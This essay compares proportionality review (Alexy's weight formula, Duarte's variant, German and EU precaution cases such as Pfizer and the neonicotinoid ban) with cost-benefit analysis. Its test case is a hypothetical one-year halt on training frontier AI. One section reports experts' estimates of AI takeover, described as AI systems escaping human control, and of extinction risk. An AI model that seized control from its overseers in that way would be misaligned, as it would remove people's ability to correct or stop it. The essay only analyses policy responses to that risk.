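# Legal proportionality and cost-benefit analysis when harm is irreversible

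## The two methods and the example used to compare them

Courts and regulators use two main procedures, proportionality and cost-benefit analysis, to decide whether a protective measure is worth its burden. A speed limit or a pesticide ban, for example, makes some people safer but restricts others or costs them money. A judge who uses proportionality compares in words how serious the restriction is and how important its aim is. An economist at a regulatory agency expresses both sides in money and compares the totals.

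Lawyers and economists developed these procedures using ordinary dangers such as road accidents and dirty air. If a rule on exhaust fumes is too lax, people fall ill, the illness shows up in the statistics, and the legislature can tighten the rule. Some harms can't be followed by a correction like this. An extinct species does not come back, and if an accident killed everybody, nobody would be left to learn from it. It is far from obvious that the two procedures still give usable answers for such harms, or that they give the same answers.

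### The four-step proportionality test

A proportionality case starts when somebody shows that a state measure restricts one of their rights. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) sets out the four steps that follow. One of its examples, a Prussian case from 1886, illustrates the steps. The police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his land to protect public safety.

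1. Legitimate aim: the judge checks that the constitution allows the state to pursue this purpose at all. Preventing accidents plainly qualifies.
2. Suitability: the judge checks that the measure has a rational connection with the aim. It does, since nobody can walk into a post that is gone.
3. Necessity: the judge looks for a milder measure that would serve the aim as well. Here there was one. The landowner could light the post after dark, so the Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled against the police.
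4. Strict-sense proportionality: if there is no milder measure, the judge weighs what the measure achieves against what it takes away, and strikes it down if the burden is out of proportion to the good.

The court in the case of the post never reached the weighing, and German courts of that time rarely did. Two decisions of 1929 show the difference weighing makes. German law allowed private citizens to detain fleeing suspects. A hunter shot and wounded a trespasser who would not stop, and the court in Jena held that the shot was lawful because the hunter had no milder means. The judges expressly refused to weigh anything further. In Hamburg, a motorist had driven into the path of an oncoming car to make it stop. The court there did weigh the interests, asking whether the danger he created stood in a correct relationship to the interest in catching the other driver.

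Rupprecht Krauss, the legal scholar who coined the term "proportionality in the narrow sense" in 1953, explained why necessity is not enough. With that step alone, he wrote, "a quite negligible public interest could lead to a severe right infringement". Peter Lerche added a point in 1961 that matters a good deal for extreme risks: people can present any measure as necessary if they define its purpose widely enough. Suppose the purpose is to make human extinction as unlikely as possible. Hardly any milder measure will do quite as well as a total ban, and then the whole decision falls to strict-sense proportionality. (Robert Alexy, the German theorist whose work now underlies most writing on the test, later gave this weighing the form of a quotient, the weight formula.)

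The proportionality test comes from German police law, which two centuries ago covered nearly everything the state did for public welfare. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794, favoured liberty in weighing harms. He taught the crown prince that the hardship averted must be greater "by a wide margin" than the harm done by restricting freedom. The code required the police to take "the necessary measures", and by the 1880s the administrative court was using those words to annul police orders. Proportionality in the strict sense became a separate step in 1958, when the Federal Constitutional Court decided a challenge to a Bavarian law on pharmacies.

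Courts across Europe adopted the test, as did courts in Canada, South Africa, New Zealand and Israel. Judges of the European Union, the European Convention on Human Rights and the World Trade Organization also adopted it, although they normally omit the legitimate-aim step. The United States is a partial exception, because its strictest form of constitutional review looks for the least restrictive means but does not regularly end with a weighing step.

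Pirker (2013), in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*, complains that the academic debate pays too little attention to how hard courts press these questions. A court shows deference when it leaves a judgment to the legislature or regulator unless that judgment is plainly wrong. English judges long used an extreme version, the *Wednesbury* standard of 1948, under which they stepped in only against a decision that no rational decision-maker could have made. French and Italian courts had comparable standards, among them "manifest error of appreciation". Stone Sweet and Mathews describe proportionality as the replacement for all of these standards and as much closer to strict review. But they also insist that the choice of test does not settle how judges will use it. A court can go through every step and still accept the regulator's estimate of the danger.

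### Cost-benefit analysis

An analyst who carries out a cost-benefit analysis lists the expected gains and losses of a measure, gives each a value in money, and compares the sums. Deaths are the awkward item. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, shows the usual conversion in one line. Suppose that workers who face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death receive $600 a year in extra pay for it. Then

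$600 ÷ 1/10,000 = $6,000,000.

Ten thousand such workers together receive $6 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists call this $6 million the "value of a statistical life", although it is the price of a small change in risk, scaled up.

An analyst can use that price to assess a rule. If a safety rule will probably save 25 lives a year, its annual benefit is 25 × $6 million, or $150 million. If it costs $100 million a year, it passes because the benefit exceeds the cost by $50 million. The prices are two decades old, but the method has not changed. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of lives saved. In Sunstein's own illustration, the best guess is 25 but the range is zero to 80, so at $6 million a life the benefit could be anywhere from zero to $480 million.

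By 2005 American presidents had required cost-benefit analyses for major regulations for more than twenty years. Officials can treat the result as binding, as a presumption that special circumstances may rebut, or as one consideration among several. The method can support intervention as well as inaction. In 2004 the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used it to argue for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, including very improbable ones, though critics such as Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling see it as an excuse for leaving dangers alone.

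The analyst must put a monetary value on every loss and a probability on every outcome, while a judge can work with terms like "serious" and "slight". The analyst's figures let other people check the calculation. The analyst also gives no extra initial weight to anyone's rights, so a dollar lost by a restricted company counts the same as a dollar's worth of safety.

### Irreversible harm, uncertainty and precaution

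Harm is irreversible when nobody can undo it at any price, or not within a time that matters. It is easy to confuse with catastrophe, but a harm can be one without being the other. In a study that Sunstein cites, the average American family was willing to pay $6 to protect the striped shiner, an endangered fish. Its disappearance would be permanent but, for most families, a small loss. A financial crash can wipe out trillions of dollars of output, yet the country's economy can return to its earlier path within ten years. Mass death is harder to classify, because every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but societies have recovered from wars and plagues that killed a large share of their people.

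Extinction-scale harm, meaning harm that would kill all or nearly all people, is vast and permanent. The usual legal remedies would also be unavailable, since there would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order compensation.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so either property is enough. Where such a threat exists, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

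Principle 15 is the best-known of several rules called the precautionary principle. All of them permit or require protection before science has established a risk, but they differ in strength. The Rio wording only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and its reference to cost leaves room for a cost-benefit test. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 wrote a stronger version, under which precautionary measures *should* follow when an activity threatens health or the environment. It also places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. The choice of rule has practical effects, as in the dispute Sunstein recalls over genetically modified crops. Many Europeans wanted strict regulation because real harm was possible, while many Americans answered that the likely benefits were far greater than the likely harms.

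That dispute depends on how much people know about the possible outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as with dice. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but cannot give them meaningful probabilities. Economists often call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Under ignorance, people cannot even list the outcomes. Sunstein, who defends cost-benefit analysis, concedes that regulators cannot carry it out without probabilities.

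### Why the question arises now for AI

In late 2026 prominent AI researchers disagree about whether their field could soon cause irreversible harm on the largest scale. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put an AI takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", speaking for himself on 16 November in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post on 9 September that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted that post the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) and rejected the idea of extinction by 2030. He argued that nobody has convincingly explained how even a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing every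 last person. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for the neural networks behind today's systems, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). On 4 October the machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan dismissed superintelligence as "a science-fiction term" in Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026).

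These people are not all estimating the same event. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems "call the shots" and humans can no longer stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the process, a weaker claim than that everyone would, in a Toronto lecture described in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In September he had already warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Such a loss could be permanent even if most people survived.

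Organised forecasts use another threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, and their numbers are mostly lower. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe of that size. On 10 September their median estimate was 0.01% for the next twelve months, rising to 0.47% for the period up to 2030 and 6% for the period up to 2050. Human experts on the institute's panel had put the 2050 figure at 2% in May and June. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's figure for 2050 is 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

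One can doubt whether these probabilities can be estimated at all. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) agrees in *The problem with P(doom)* that nobody knows how. Forecasters normally earn trust by making dated predictions and seeing who was right, which does not work for human extinction. If this doubt is justified, advanced AI belongs under Knightian uncertainty, and the percentages above are closer to expressions of worry than to measurements.

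Some researchers already want a pause of some kind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Patel this could take six to twelve months. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

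### The example rule

To compare the two methods it helps to have one measure with fixed numbers. In the example rule, a state halts the training of the largest AI models for one year. The halt costs 1% of GDP. Where GDP is $85,000 a head, that comes to $850 for each person. During the year researchers test the systems that already exist, and the testing exposes one in ten of the systems that would otherwise have turned out lethal. Without the halt, the chance that AI kills everyone is 1.0%. With it, the chance is

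1.0% × (1 − 1/10) = 0.9%.

The rule reduces the danger by a tenth, or by one chance in a thousand. Both descriptions are correct, but the first sounds much more impressive, so both are worth remembering when someone calls the benefit of such a rule large or small.

All of these numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured what a year of testing would find. Hubinger would start from a figure at least ten times as high, while LeCun would presumably start close to zero. A real halt would also raise questions about developers in other countries, stolen models and companies that cheat. The example leaves these questions out so that any difference between a judge's answer and an economist's comes from their methods rather than their facts.

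## How strict-sense proportionality gives weight to harms

In strict-sense proportionality, a judge must compare two unlike things, such as the freedom of tobacco companies and the health of smokers. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that no rational standards exist for this comparison, so judges weigh arbitrarily or out of habit. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) answered by breaking the comparison into parts and writing them as a fraction.

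### The two laws of balancing

Alexy starts with his Law of Balancing, under which the more a measure takes away from one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The judge assesses that importance by estimating how badly the competing right or principle would suffer if the state did nothing. The judge therefore compares two harms, one that the measure causes and one that would follow without it.

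He grades these harms as light, moderate or serious, and finds the grades in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court regarded a duty to print health warnings on tobacco products as a minor restriction of the producers' freedom. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious one. The health risks of smoking are great, so the court called the result "obvious" and upheld the warnings.

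His other main case, which involves no costs or death rates, concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court saw the award as a serious interference with free expression. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke about people's names and did the officer moderate harm at most, so it could not justify damages. Calling him a "cripple" was a serious humiliation. Because the harm was serious on both sides, the court let the damages for that insult stand.

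A second law concerns evidence. The more heavily a measure interferes with a constitutional right, the more certain its factual premises must be. Alexy calls this the Epistemic Law of Balancing and renames the first law the Substantive Law.

### The weight formula and its scales

The weight formula combines both laws. Each side gets three scores, which the judge multiplies:

- I, the seriousness of the interference in this case;
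- W, the abstract weight of the principle, meaning its importance apart from any case;
- R, the reliability of the factual assumptions.

She then divides one product by the other. Alexy writes the restricted right on top, but turning the fraction over changes no verdict. With the protected interest (p) on top and the restricted right (r) below, a result above 1 favours the protective measure:

(Iₚ × Wₚ × Rₚ) ÷ (Iᵣ × Wᵣ × Rᵣ)

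Seriousness is 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Abstract weight (W) uses the same three numbers. Many constitutional principles have equal abstract weight, in which case W cancels out, but Alexy thinks the right to life outranks a general freedom to do as one likes. Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely "not evidently false", so doubt can reduce a side's weight to no less than a quarter of its full value.

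Alexy numbers the three grades 1, 2 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3. This makes no difference if all that counts is which harm is more serious, since the more serious harm prevails either way. His reason becomes clear when he divides each grade into three again, which gives nine steps from "light-light" to "serious-serious", numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Suppose the state imprisons a man for life for throwing a cigar stub into the street. If the steps ran from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracted, the man's freedom would outweigh the state's reason for imprisoning him by 8 points. With doubling and division, it does so by 256 to 1. Alexy prefers the second result because he believes a right's resistance grows faster than the interference with it.

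Once the weighing includes the reliability of the evidence, the spacing between values matters even on a three-step scale. On a scale of 1, 2 and 4, a serious harm on plausible evidence counts as half of 4, which equals the 2 given to a certain, moderate burden. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the same harm would count as only 1.5, and the burden would outweigh it.

If the result is exactly 1, the burden and the good weigh the same, and the measure stands. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, traces this to the usual definition of strict-sense proportionality. A measure fails only if the burden outweighs the good, so the government need not show that the good outweighs the burden. In a tie, the constitution lets the legislature choose whether to act. Borowski points out that giving the government the benefit of the doubt is a substantive decision, which the structure of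 balancing does not settle.

The number of steps on the scale affects how much power judges have. When abstract weights and reliability are equal, three of the nine possible pairings on the three-step scale are ties, compared with nine of 81 on the nine-step scale.

### The example rule on three steps and on nine

Suppose AI companies and researchers challenge the example rule, the one-year halt on training the largest models. The halt burdens them much more than a warning label would, but it ends after a year and leaves existing systems in use, so a judge could reasonably call the burden moderate. The burden is also certain, because the halt restricts them whether or not AI is dangerous. Extinction is clearly a serious harm. If the abstract weights are equal, the result is 4 × R ÷ 2 on the three-step scale and 256 × R ÷ 16 on the nine-step scale, where a burden in the middle of the moderate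 range scores 16.

| Evidence for the danger and for the halt's effect | R | Three steps | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Plausible | 1/2 | 1 | 8 |
| Not evidently false | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |

On a three-step scale, the result depends entirely on the evidence for the halt. Hubinger and LeCun are so far apart that a court would hardly call that evidence reliable. If the evidence is plausible, there is a tie, and the legislature may impose the halt or decline to. Alexy's reconstruction of the German Constitutional Court's 1994 cannabis decision uses the same values, since the danger to public health was serious, the court considered the evidence for it "maintainable", and the restriction of liberty was certain. If the evidence for the halt is only "not evidently false", the halt is unconstitutional.

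On the nine-step scale, the halt passes easily in every row, though neither the facts nor the judge's opinion of them has changed. Extinction now weighs 16 times as much as a moderate burden instead of twice as much, while weak evidence still divides a weight by at most four.

A judge who refines one scale should arguably refine the reliability scale too. Alexy allows for this, and Borowski provides a nine-step scale on which reliability halves at each step, from 1 to 1/256. The weakest evidence then gives 256 × 1/256 ÷ 16, or 1/16, and the halt fails by a wide margin. To pass, the halt needs evidence with a reliability of at least 1/16, the middle step. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of scales, and a constitution doesn't specify which ones a judge should use.

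The court's other choices also change the results. If it calls the burden serious, the three-step results halve, and the halt survives only if the evidence is reliable, and then only as a tie. The same happens if the court counts business freedom and freedom of research as two moderate burdens, because the extended formula adds up principles that do not overlap. If it ranks life one step above business freedom in the abstract, the results double, and even the weakest evidence produces a tie.

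Alexy would probably say that this takes the arithmetic too seriously, because he presents the numbers as an illustration and says the real premises are judgments about interference, importance and reliability. But he also draws conclusions from the arithmetic, and those conclusions are reliable only if the scales are sound. In the cannabis case, he infers from the other scores that the ban's interference with liberty cannot have been more than moderate, because a serious interference would have made the ban unconstitutional.

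### One death and eight billion

Extinction gets the top score on either scale, but so do many other harms. In the cigar stub example, the lifelong imprisonment of one man already scores 256, the highest score. His death would presumably count as at least as serious, so it would get the same score as the death of everyone.

This can produce perverse results. Suppose the halt delayed a medicine and one identifiable patient would certainly die. On a three-step scale, her death scores 4 with a reliability of 1. Extinction also scores 4, but its weight falls to 2 if the evidence for it is plausible rather than certain. Her death then outweighs the extinction of everyone, including her.

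More steps at the top of the scale would help, but Alexy rules out scales much finer than nine steps. He argues that judges must justify a classification in words, and that nobody understands a phrase like "seriously slightly moderate". Adding up eight billion rights to life seems unlikely to help either because, as Borowski reports, the extended formula adds principles only so far as they differ in substance, and these are all the same right. Segatti (2026), in *Prioridad de la libertad, dinámicas inter-temporales y heterogeneidad de los intereses*, makes the related complaint that formulas of this kind obscure how they combine the interests of different people.

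He also objects that they leave out the later effects of present decisions. This matters for irreversible harm because irreversibility has no separate variable. Extinction is permanent, whereas a state can lift a halt after a year. A judge may consider permanence when she scores seriousness, and this can raise the score for smaller losses, perhaps from moderate to serious if a species would disappear for good. But extinction-scale harm is already at the top of the scale, so considering its permanence can't raise its score.

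Probability has no variable either. The example rule lowers the chance of extinction from 1.0% to 0.9%, and a judge can deal with that in two ways. One is to score extinction itself and let R stand for all the doubt, as in the table. A 1% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk can then both end up at the minimum of 1/4, although the first is ten million times as large. To dismiss the smaller risk, she has to reject it before weighing, roughly as the German court did with fears about a particle collider.

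She can instead score the change in risk, which is one chance in a thousand. Nobody has said whether such a chance of extinction is light, moderate or serious. If she calls it light, the halt fails on the three-step scale even with perfect evidence, because 1 ÷ 2 is less than 1.

Reliability is a poor substitute for probability. The chance of rolling a six is only one in six, but people know it very reliably. A well-measured risk of one in a billion could have an R of 1, while a contested estimate of 10% gets 1/2 or less.

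### More certainty for heavier burdens

The *Rio Declaration* relaxes the demand for certainty when the threatened harm is grave, whereas Alexy's second law raises that demand when the measure's interference with a right is grave. The two hardly conflict when a precaution imposes little burden, but measures strong enough to meaningfully reduce an extreme risk tend to be burdensome. Suppose the state replaced the one-year halt with a permanent ban, and a court called that a serious interference. On the three-step scale, plausible evidence of extinction would give 4 × 1/2 ÷ 4, or 1/2. Because this is below 1, the ban would be disproportionate.

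The discount for doubt also mostly reduces the weight of the harm that a restriction should prevent, because that harm lies in the future and is usually uncertain, whereas people feel the restriction at once. Borowski illustrates this with an imaginary limit on nitrogen oxide from brown-coal power plants, 150 milligrams per cubic metre of waste gas. He gives the plants' business freedom and the environment equal scores, so they tie and the limit stands. He then supposes that the environmental damage is only plausible, which halves the environment's weight and makes the limit unconstitutional.

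This is odd because the three grades of reliability come from three levels of scrutiny that the court had distinguished for a legislature's factual forecasts. At the mildest level, the court defers to the legislature and accepts any forecast that is not evidently wrong. In the weight formula, however, rating a forecast "not evidently false" reduces the weight of the legislature's case by three quarters.

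Borowski wants to restore the deference with a separate term. When a court reviews a law, he adds weight for respect towards the legislature's decision, and this weight increases with the uncertainty. In the power-plant example, a bonus of 128 restores the tie. A laxer limit of 300 milligrams also survives review, because the bonus goes to whichever decision the legislature made. Applied to AI, this would protect a parliament's decision whether it imposes the halt or refuses to. However, Borowski chose 128 to produce the tie, and he concedes that his reconstruction raises a great many questions.

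There is a good reason for the second law. Without it, a government could justify nearly any restriction by naming a catastrophe that nobody can disprove. In the nine-step column, extinction on the weakest evidence still weighs 64, which ties with the lowest grade of serious interference. A judge who used those scales would have little ground for refusing even harsh measures against imaginary threats, if the threats were large enough.

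### Should a grave harm make up for weak evidence?

In Alexy's fraction, a high score for seriousness can compensate for a low score for reliability. The Lisbon legal theorist David Duarte thinks the two laws of balancing do not permit this. His *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula* (2021) proposes an alternative, and a 2026 issue of the Argentine journal *Discusiones* is devoted to that alternative.

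As he restates it in *Una vez más* (2026), a measure must pass two tests in turn:

gains ÷ losses ≥ 1, and then certainty ÷ losses ≥ 1.

The gains are those of the protected principle and the losses those of the restricted one. All three quantities use the nine steps, so certainty runs from 1 for ignorance to 256 for full knowledge. A measure that fails either test is disproportionate. Abstract weight, which Duarte calls a "moral parasite", is left out because neither law includes it. In a reply to his critics, *A Propósito de una fórmula pura* (2026), he explains that moral reasons still count when a judge justifies her scores, but he rejects a built-in ranking of principles that formally have the same status.

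In his own example, gains and losses are both 64, the protected principle has four times the abstract weight of the other, and the evidence is middling, with a certainty of 16. Alexy's formula gives 4, so the measure passes. In Duarte's version, the measure passes the first test (64 ÷ 64) but fails the second (16 ÷ 64).

Although Duarte's formula stops a huge harm from making up for thin evidence, it gives the same result as Alexy's for the example rule if both use nine steps throughout and the abstract weights are equal. Alexy's formula requires that 256 × R be at least 16, so R must be at least 1/16, the middle step. Duarte's second test requires a certainty of at least 16, which is the same step. His test works like Alexy's with the harm always set at the maximum, which is where extinction already sits. This fits the view of Moreso, another contributor to the exchange, that Duarte has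 extended Alexy's approach and corrected it in one respect. The formulas give different results if the judge ranks life above business freedom, or if she leaves reliability on three steps as in the table.

Duarte also gives courts a margin for scores that are open to dispute. Under the strictest review, a judge strikes down any measure that scores below 1. Under milder forms, she strikes down only measures that score below 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. On the three-step scale, the example rule with the weakest evidence scores exactly 1/2 on the second test, so only a court applying the strictest review would annul it.

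In *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, Silva Sampaio (2026) criticises the scales in Duarte's weight formula. He argues that people can say one loss is greater than another, or much greater, but that "64 times as great" has no meaning without a unit of measurement. He compares dividing gains by losses to dividing the footballer Peter Crouch's height by George Best's weight. He adds that finer scales produce fewer ties and so move power from legislatures to courts. Duarte replies that his scale is deliberately imprecise, that its end points (a principle fully satisfied or not at all) are fixed, and that anyone who dislikes nine steps can use three.

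The example rule supports Silva Sampaio, because moving from three steps to nine turns an unconstitutional halt into a clearly constitutional one, which could not happen if the numbers were harmless shorthand. He proposes dropping the numbers and speaking of reasons for and against a measure, with other facts that strengthen or weaken those reasons. A judge could then say that thin evidence weakens the case for the halt without pretending to know by how much. But she would still have to decide whether the weakened case is strong enough, and his model has no threshold for that.

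### What the German court does when it strikes down a law

The Federal Constitutional Court reasons much as Alexy describes when it settles a conflict between two private parties, as in the *Titanic* case, or when it upholds a statute, as with tobacco and cannabis. It seldom does so when it strikes a statute down. More than 85% of its judgments against statutes at the last step of the test fall under four narrower kinds of argument, although the classification of cases is open to some dispute.

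In one kind of case, the court accepts the law's aim but changes who pays for it. The state of Hesse required publishers to give its libraries a free copy of every work, and a publisher of expensive art catalogues with small print runs complained. The court upheld the duty but required compensation where the cost was so high. The case is also an example of another kind, in which the court gives relief to a small group that a generally acceptable law burdens unusually heavily.

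Elsewhere the court points to inconsistency. German law once required public notice when a person lost legal capacity through alcoholism or reckless spending, supposedly so that others could trust their legal dealings. These cases made up only a tenth of all losses of legal capacity, and the law required no notice for the rest. The judges suspected that the real purpose was to stigmatise the people named.

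The measure may also be poorly suited to its aim. In 2007 the court considered a law that made hoof technicians train in all of a farrier's techniques. It held that theoretical knowledge of the wider range was enough, because a technician could send a difficult horse to a farrier.

Most of the remaining judgments concern criminal law and procedure. In these, the court does find that a public purpose weighs too little, but it makes only minor changes to the law, such as shortening the list of crimes for which the police may use a certain measure, and leaves the main purpose intact.

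If the court treated the example rule the same way, it probably would not find that the danger of extinction weighs too little to justify a halt. It might order compensation for a small company whose only project the halt stops, or ask why the state restricts some systems but not equally dangerous ones. The formula's result of 1/2 on weak evidence therefore probably overstates the risk that German judges would strike down the whole halt.

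## How EU courts review precautionary measures

When a firm challenges a precautionary measure, EU judges weigh its burden against its aim even less than German judges, who rarely strike down a statute on that ground. Both tests formally end with this weighing. EU judges check whether the regulator had a proper scientific evaluation, whether the measure is manifestly inappropriate for its aim, and whether the regulator examined the consequences before acting. The leading cases concern animal feed, medicines and pesticides.

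### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

Much of this review is based on the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which set guidelines for decisions by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under these guidelines, officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and identifies the uncertainty at each stage. A lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction, and officials should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. Whether the risk is acceptable is then a political decision, and the answer may be to do nothing.

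A measure must also be proportionate, but the Commission uses the word in an unusual sense. It compares the measure with the level of protection the authorities have chosen, whereas strict-sense proportionality compares the measure's burden with its benefit. An authority that chooses a very high level of protection can therefore justify very burdensome measures, which is close to Lerche's worry about widely defined purposes. However, the Commission says that a measure may not aim at zero risk, and that a total ban is not always a proportionate response, though it is sometimes the only possible one.

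As a separate requirement, officials must compare the likely short- and long-term consequences of acting with those of not acting, and the measure must bring an overall advantage. They should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible, but the Commission does not limit the comparison to economics. Officials may also consider how well each option works and whether the public would accept it. A society may be willing to pay more to protect something it values highly, such as health or the environment.

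The Commission adds that public health should weigh more than economic considerations, but it does not explain how much more, so two officials could follow its guidelines and reach opposite decisions. Cost-benefit analysis does not give health this priority.

Precautionary measures are also provisional. They may continue for as long as the data are incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. Research must continue in the meantime, and the authorities must re-examine the measure as the science develops. The example rule, the one-year halt on training the largest AI models, differs because it ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests have found.

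### Pfizer and Artegodan

Two 2002 judgments established similar ideas in case law. In *Pfizer*, the company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that this resistance would spread to people. The General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld the ban, although the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate danger.

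In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union still took many of its rules from *Pfizer*. Scientific experts must assess the risk but need not prove it. A regulator may act on a risk that the available data adequately support, but not on "mere conjecture". The politically responsible institutions decide how much risk society should accept. In doing so, they may consider how severe the damage would be and whether it would be delayed, persistent or reversible.

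EU law therefore treats irreversibility as a separate factor, which the weight formula does not. However, irreversibility affects how much risk the regulator chooses to accept, rather than a weighing by the judges. A regulator may refuse a probability of permanent damage that it would accept if the damage were repairable, and the judges will normally respect that choice.

The *Pfizer* judges also called cost-benefit analysis a particular expression of proportionality in risk management, but later judgments show that EU judges expect little arithmetic.

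*Artegodan* concerned appetite suppressants that the Commission had ordered off the market. The judges described precaution as a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to prevent specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to give these interests precedence over economic ones. The Commission still needed evidence for its decision, and the drug companies won partly because the Commission had no new scientific data to justify changing its position.

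### The evidence against the neonicotinoids

The fullest example of this review is the dispute over neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of these products led to the loss of honeybee colonies in several countries. In a 2012 study, researchers tracked bees with radio tags and found that doses too small to kill a bee directly could still stop it from finding its way home. In another study that year, bumblebee colonies grew more slowly after exposure and produced 85% fewer queens.

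The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess three of the substances and gave it about eight months. In January 2013, EFSA reported that some uses posed high acute risks to bees and that there were many gaps in the data. In May the Commission prohibited most uses on around 100 crops, including rapeseed, maize and sunflowers, and all use by amateur gardeners. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, went to court, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation.

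A manufacturer that wants approval for a new pesticide has to show that the pesticide meets the legal criteria. Here the Commission was restricting existing approvals, so it had the burden of proof. But according to the General Court of the European Union, the Commission only needed solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubts about whether the substances still met the criteria. It did not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

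The judges then apply the manifest-error standard to the regulator's assessment of complex facts. To win, a firm must bring enough evidence to make that assessment implausible. Showing that another reading of the data is better is not enough, because the judges do not replace the regulator's assessment with their own. To balance this deference, they require the regulator to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and to give reasons.

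The standard is lenient, but the judges still examined the evidence. EFSA had assessed seed treatments and granules, yet the Commission also banned most spraying on leaves because it thought the risks were similar. It argued that the insecticide could move from a sprayed leaf to the pollen. Its only support was one study of a different, less toxic neonicotinoid. Bayer responded with an unpublished review, written by two of its employees with the stated purpose of showing that the residues would be negligible. The court found neither side convincing. The Commission won on another argument, that some of the spray lands on the soil, where roots can take it up. Syngenta replied that its product breaks down quickly, with a half-life of 30 days, while Greenpeace put the half-life at up to hundreds of days. This left the matter uncertain, and the court upheld the ban.

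The manufacturers also wanted time to fill the gaps in the data, which would have taken at least one or two years, but the court held that the Commission did not have to wait. In *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, Bozzini and Stokes (2018) object to how the judges separate scientific assessment from political choice. They argue that EFSA's deadline was a political choice that also determined which evidence the scientists could consider. For instance, a new guidance document on testing was not ready in time. This is a good point, and for a fast-moving technology the deadline could decide much of the outcome.

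### Why so little balancing takes place

In principle, EU judges check whether a measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate in the strict sense. In agricultural matters, however, they annul a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective. Their reason is that the treaties give the EU institutions political responsibility in this field.

The ban on indoor use by amateurs shows how much discretion this test leaves a regulator. The court accepted that indoor use was unlikely to harm bees if people followed the instructions, but some buyers might use the product in the garden. According to Bayer, about 80% of people in a survey said they read pesticide labels always or most of the time, but the judges checked the survey and found that the figure was 66%. Since a third of users read the label only sometimes or never, the court upheld the ban.

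Syngenta and Bayer's more serious objection was that the restrictions might harm bees, because farmers who could no longer use neonicotinoids would turn to older products that they would have to spray in higher doses. The court agreed that the Commission should have expected some of this. However, the Humboldt study, an economic study the manufacturers had commissioned, did not examine how the substitutes would affect bees. The possible harm was therefore not enough to make the measure manifestly inappropriate. An economist would first want an estimate of the net effect on bees, because without one it is unclear whether the restrictions help or harm them.

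In its discussion of proportionality, the court never weighs the losses of farmers and manufacturers against the expected gain for bees, partly because the firms mainly argued that the measure went further than necessary. The rules also leave the court little to weigh, because the regulator decides which risk is unacceptable and environmental protection takes precedence over economic considerations. Protecting the environment can therefore justify even substantial losses for certain companies. As a result, the test of proportionality in the strict sense rules out little more than measures whose burden is grossly out of proportion to their aim.

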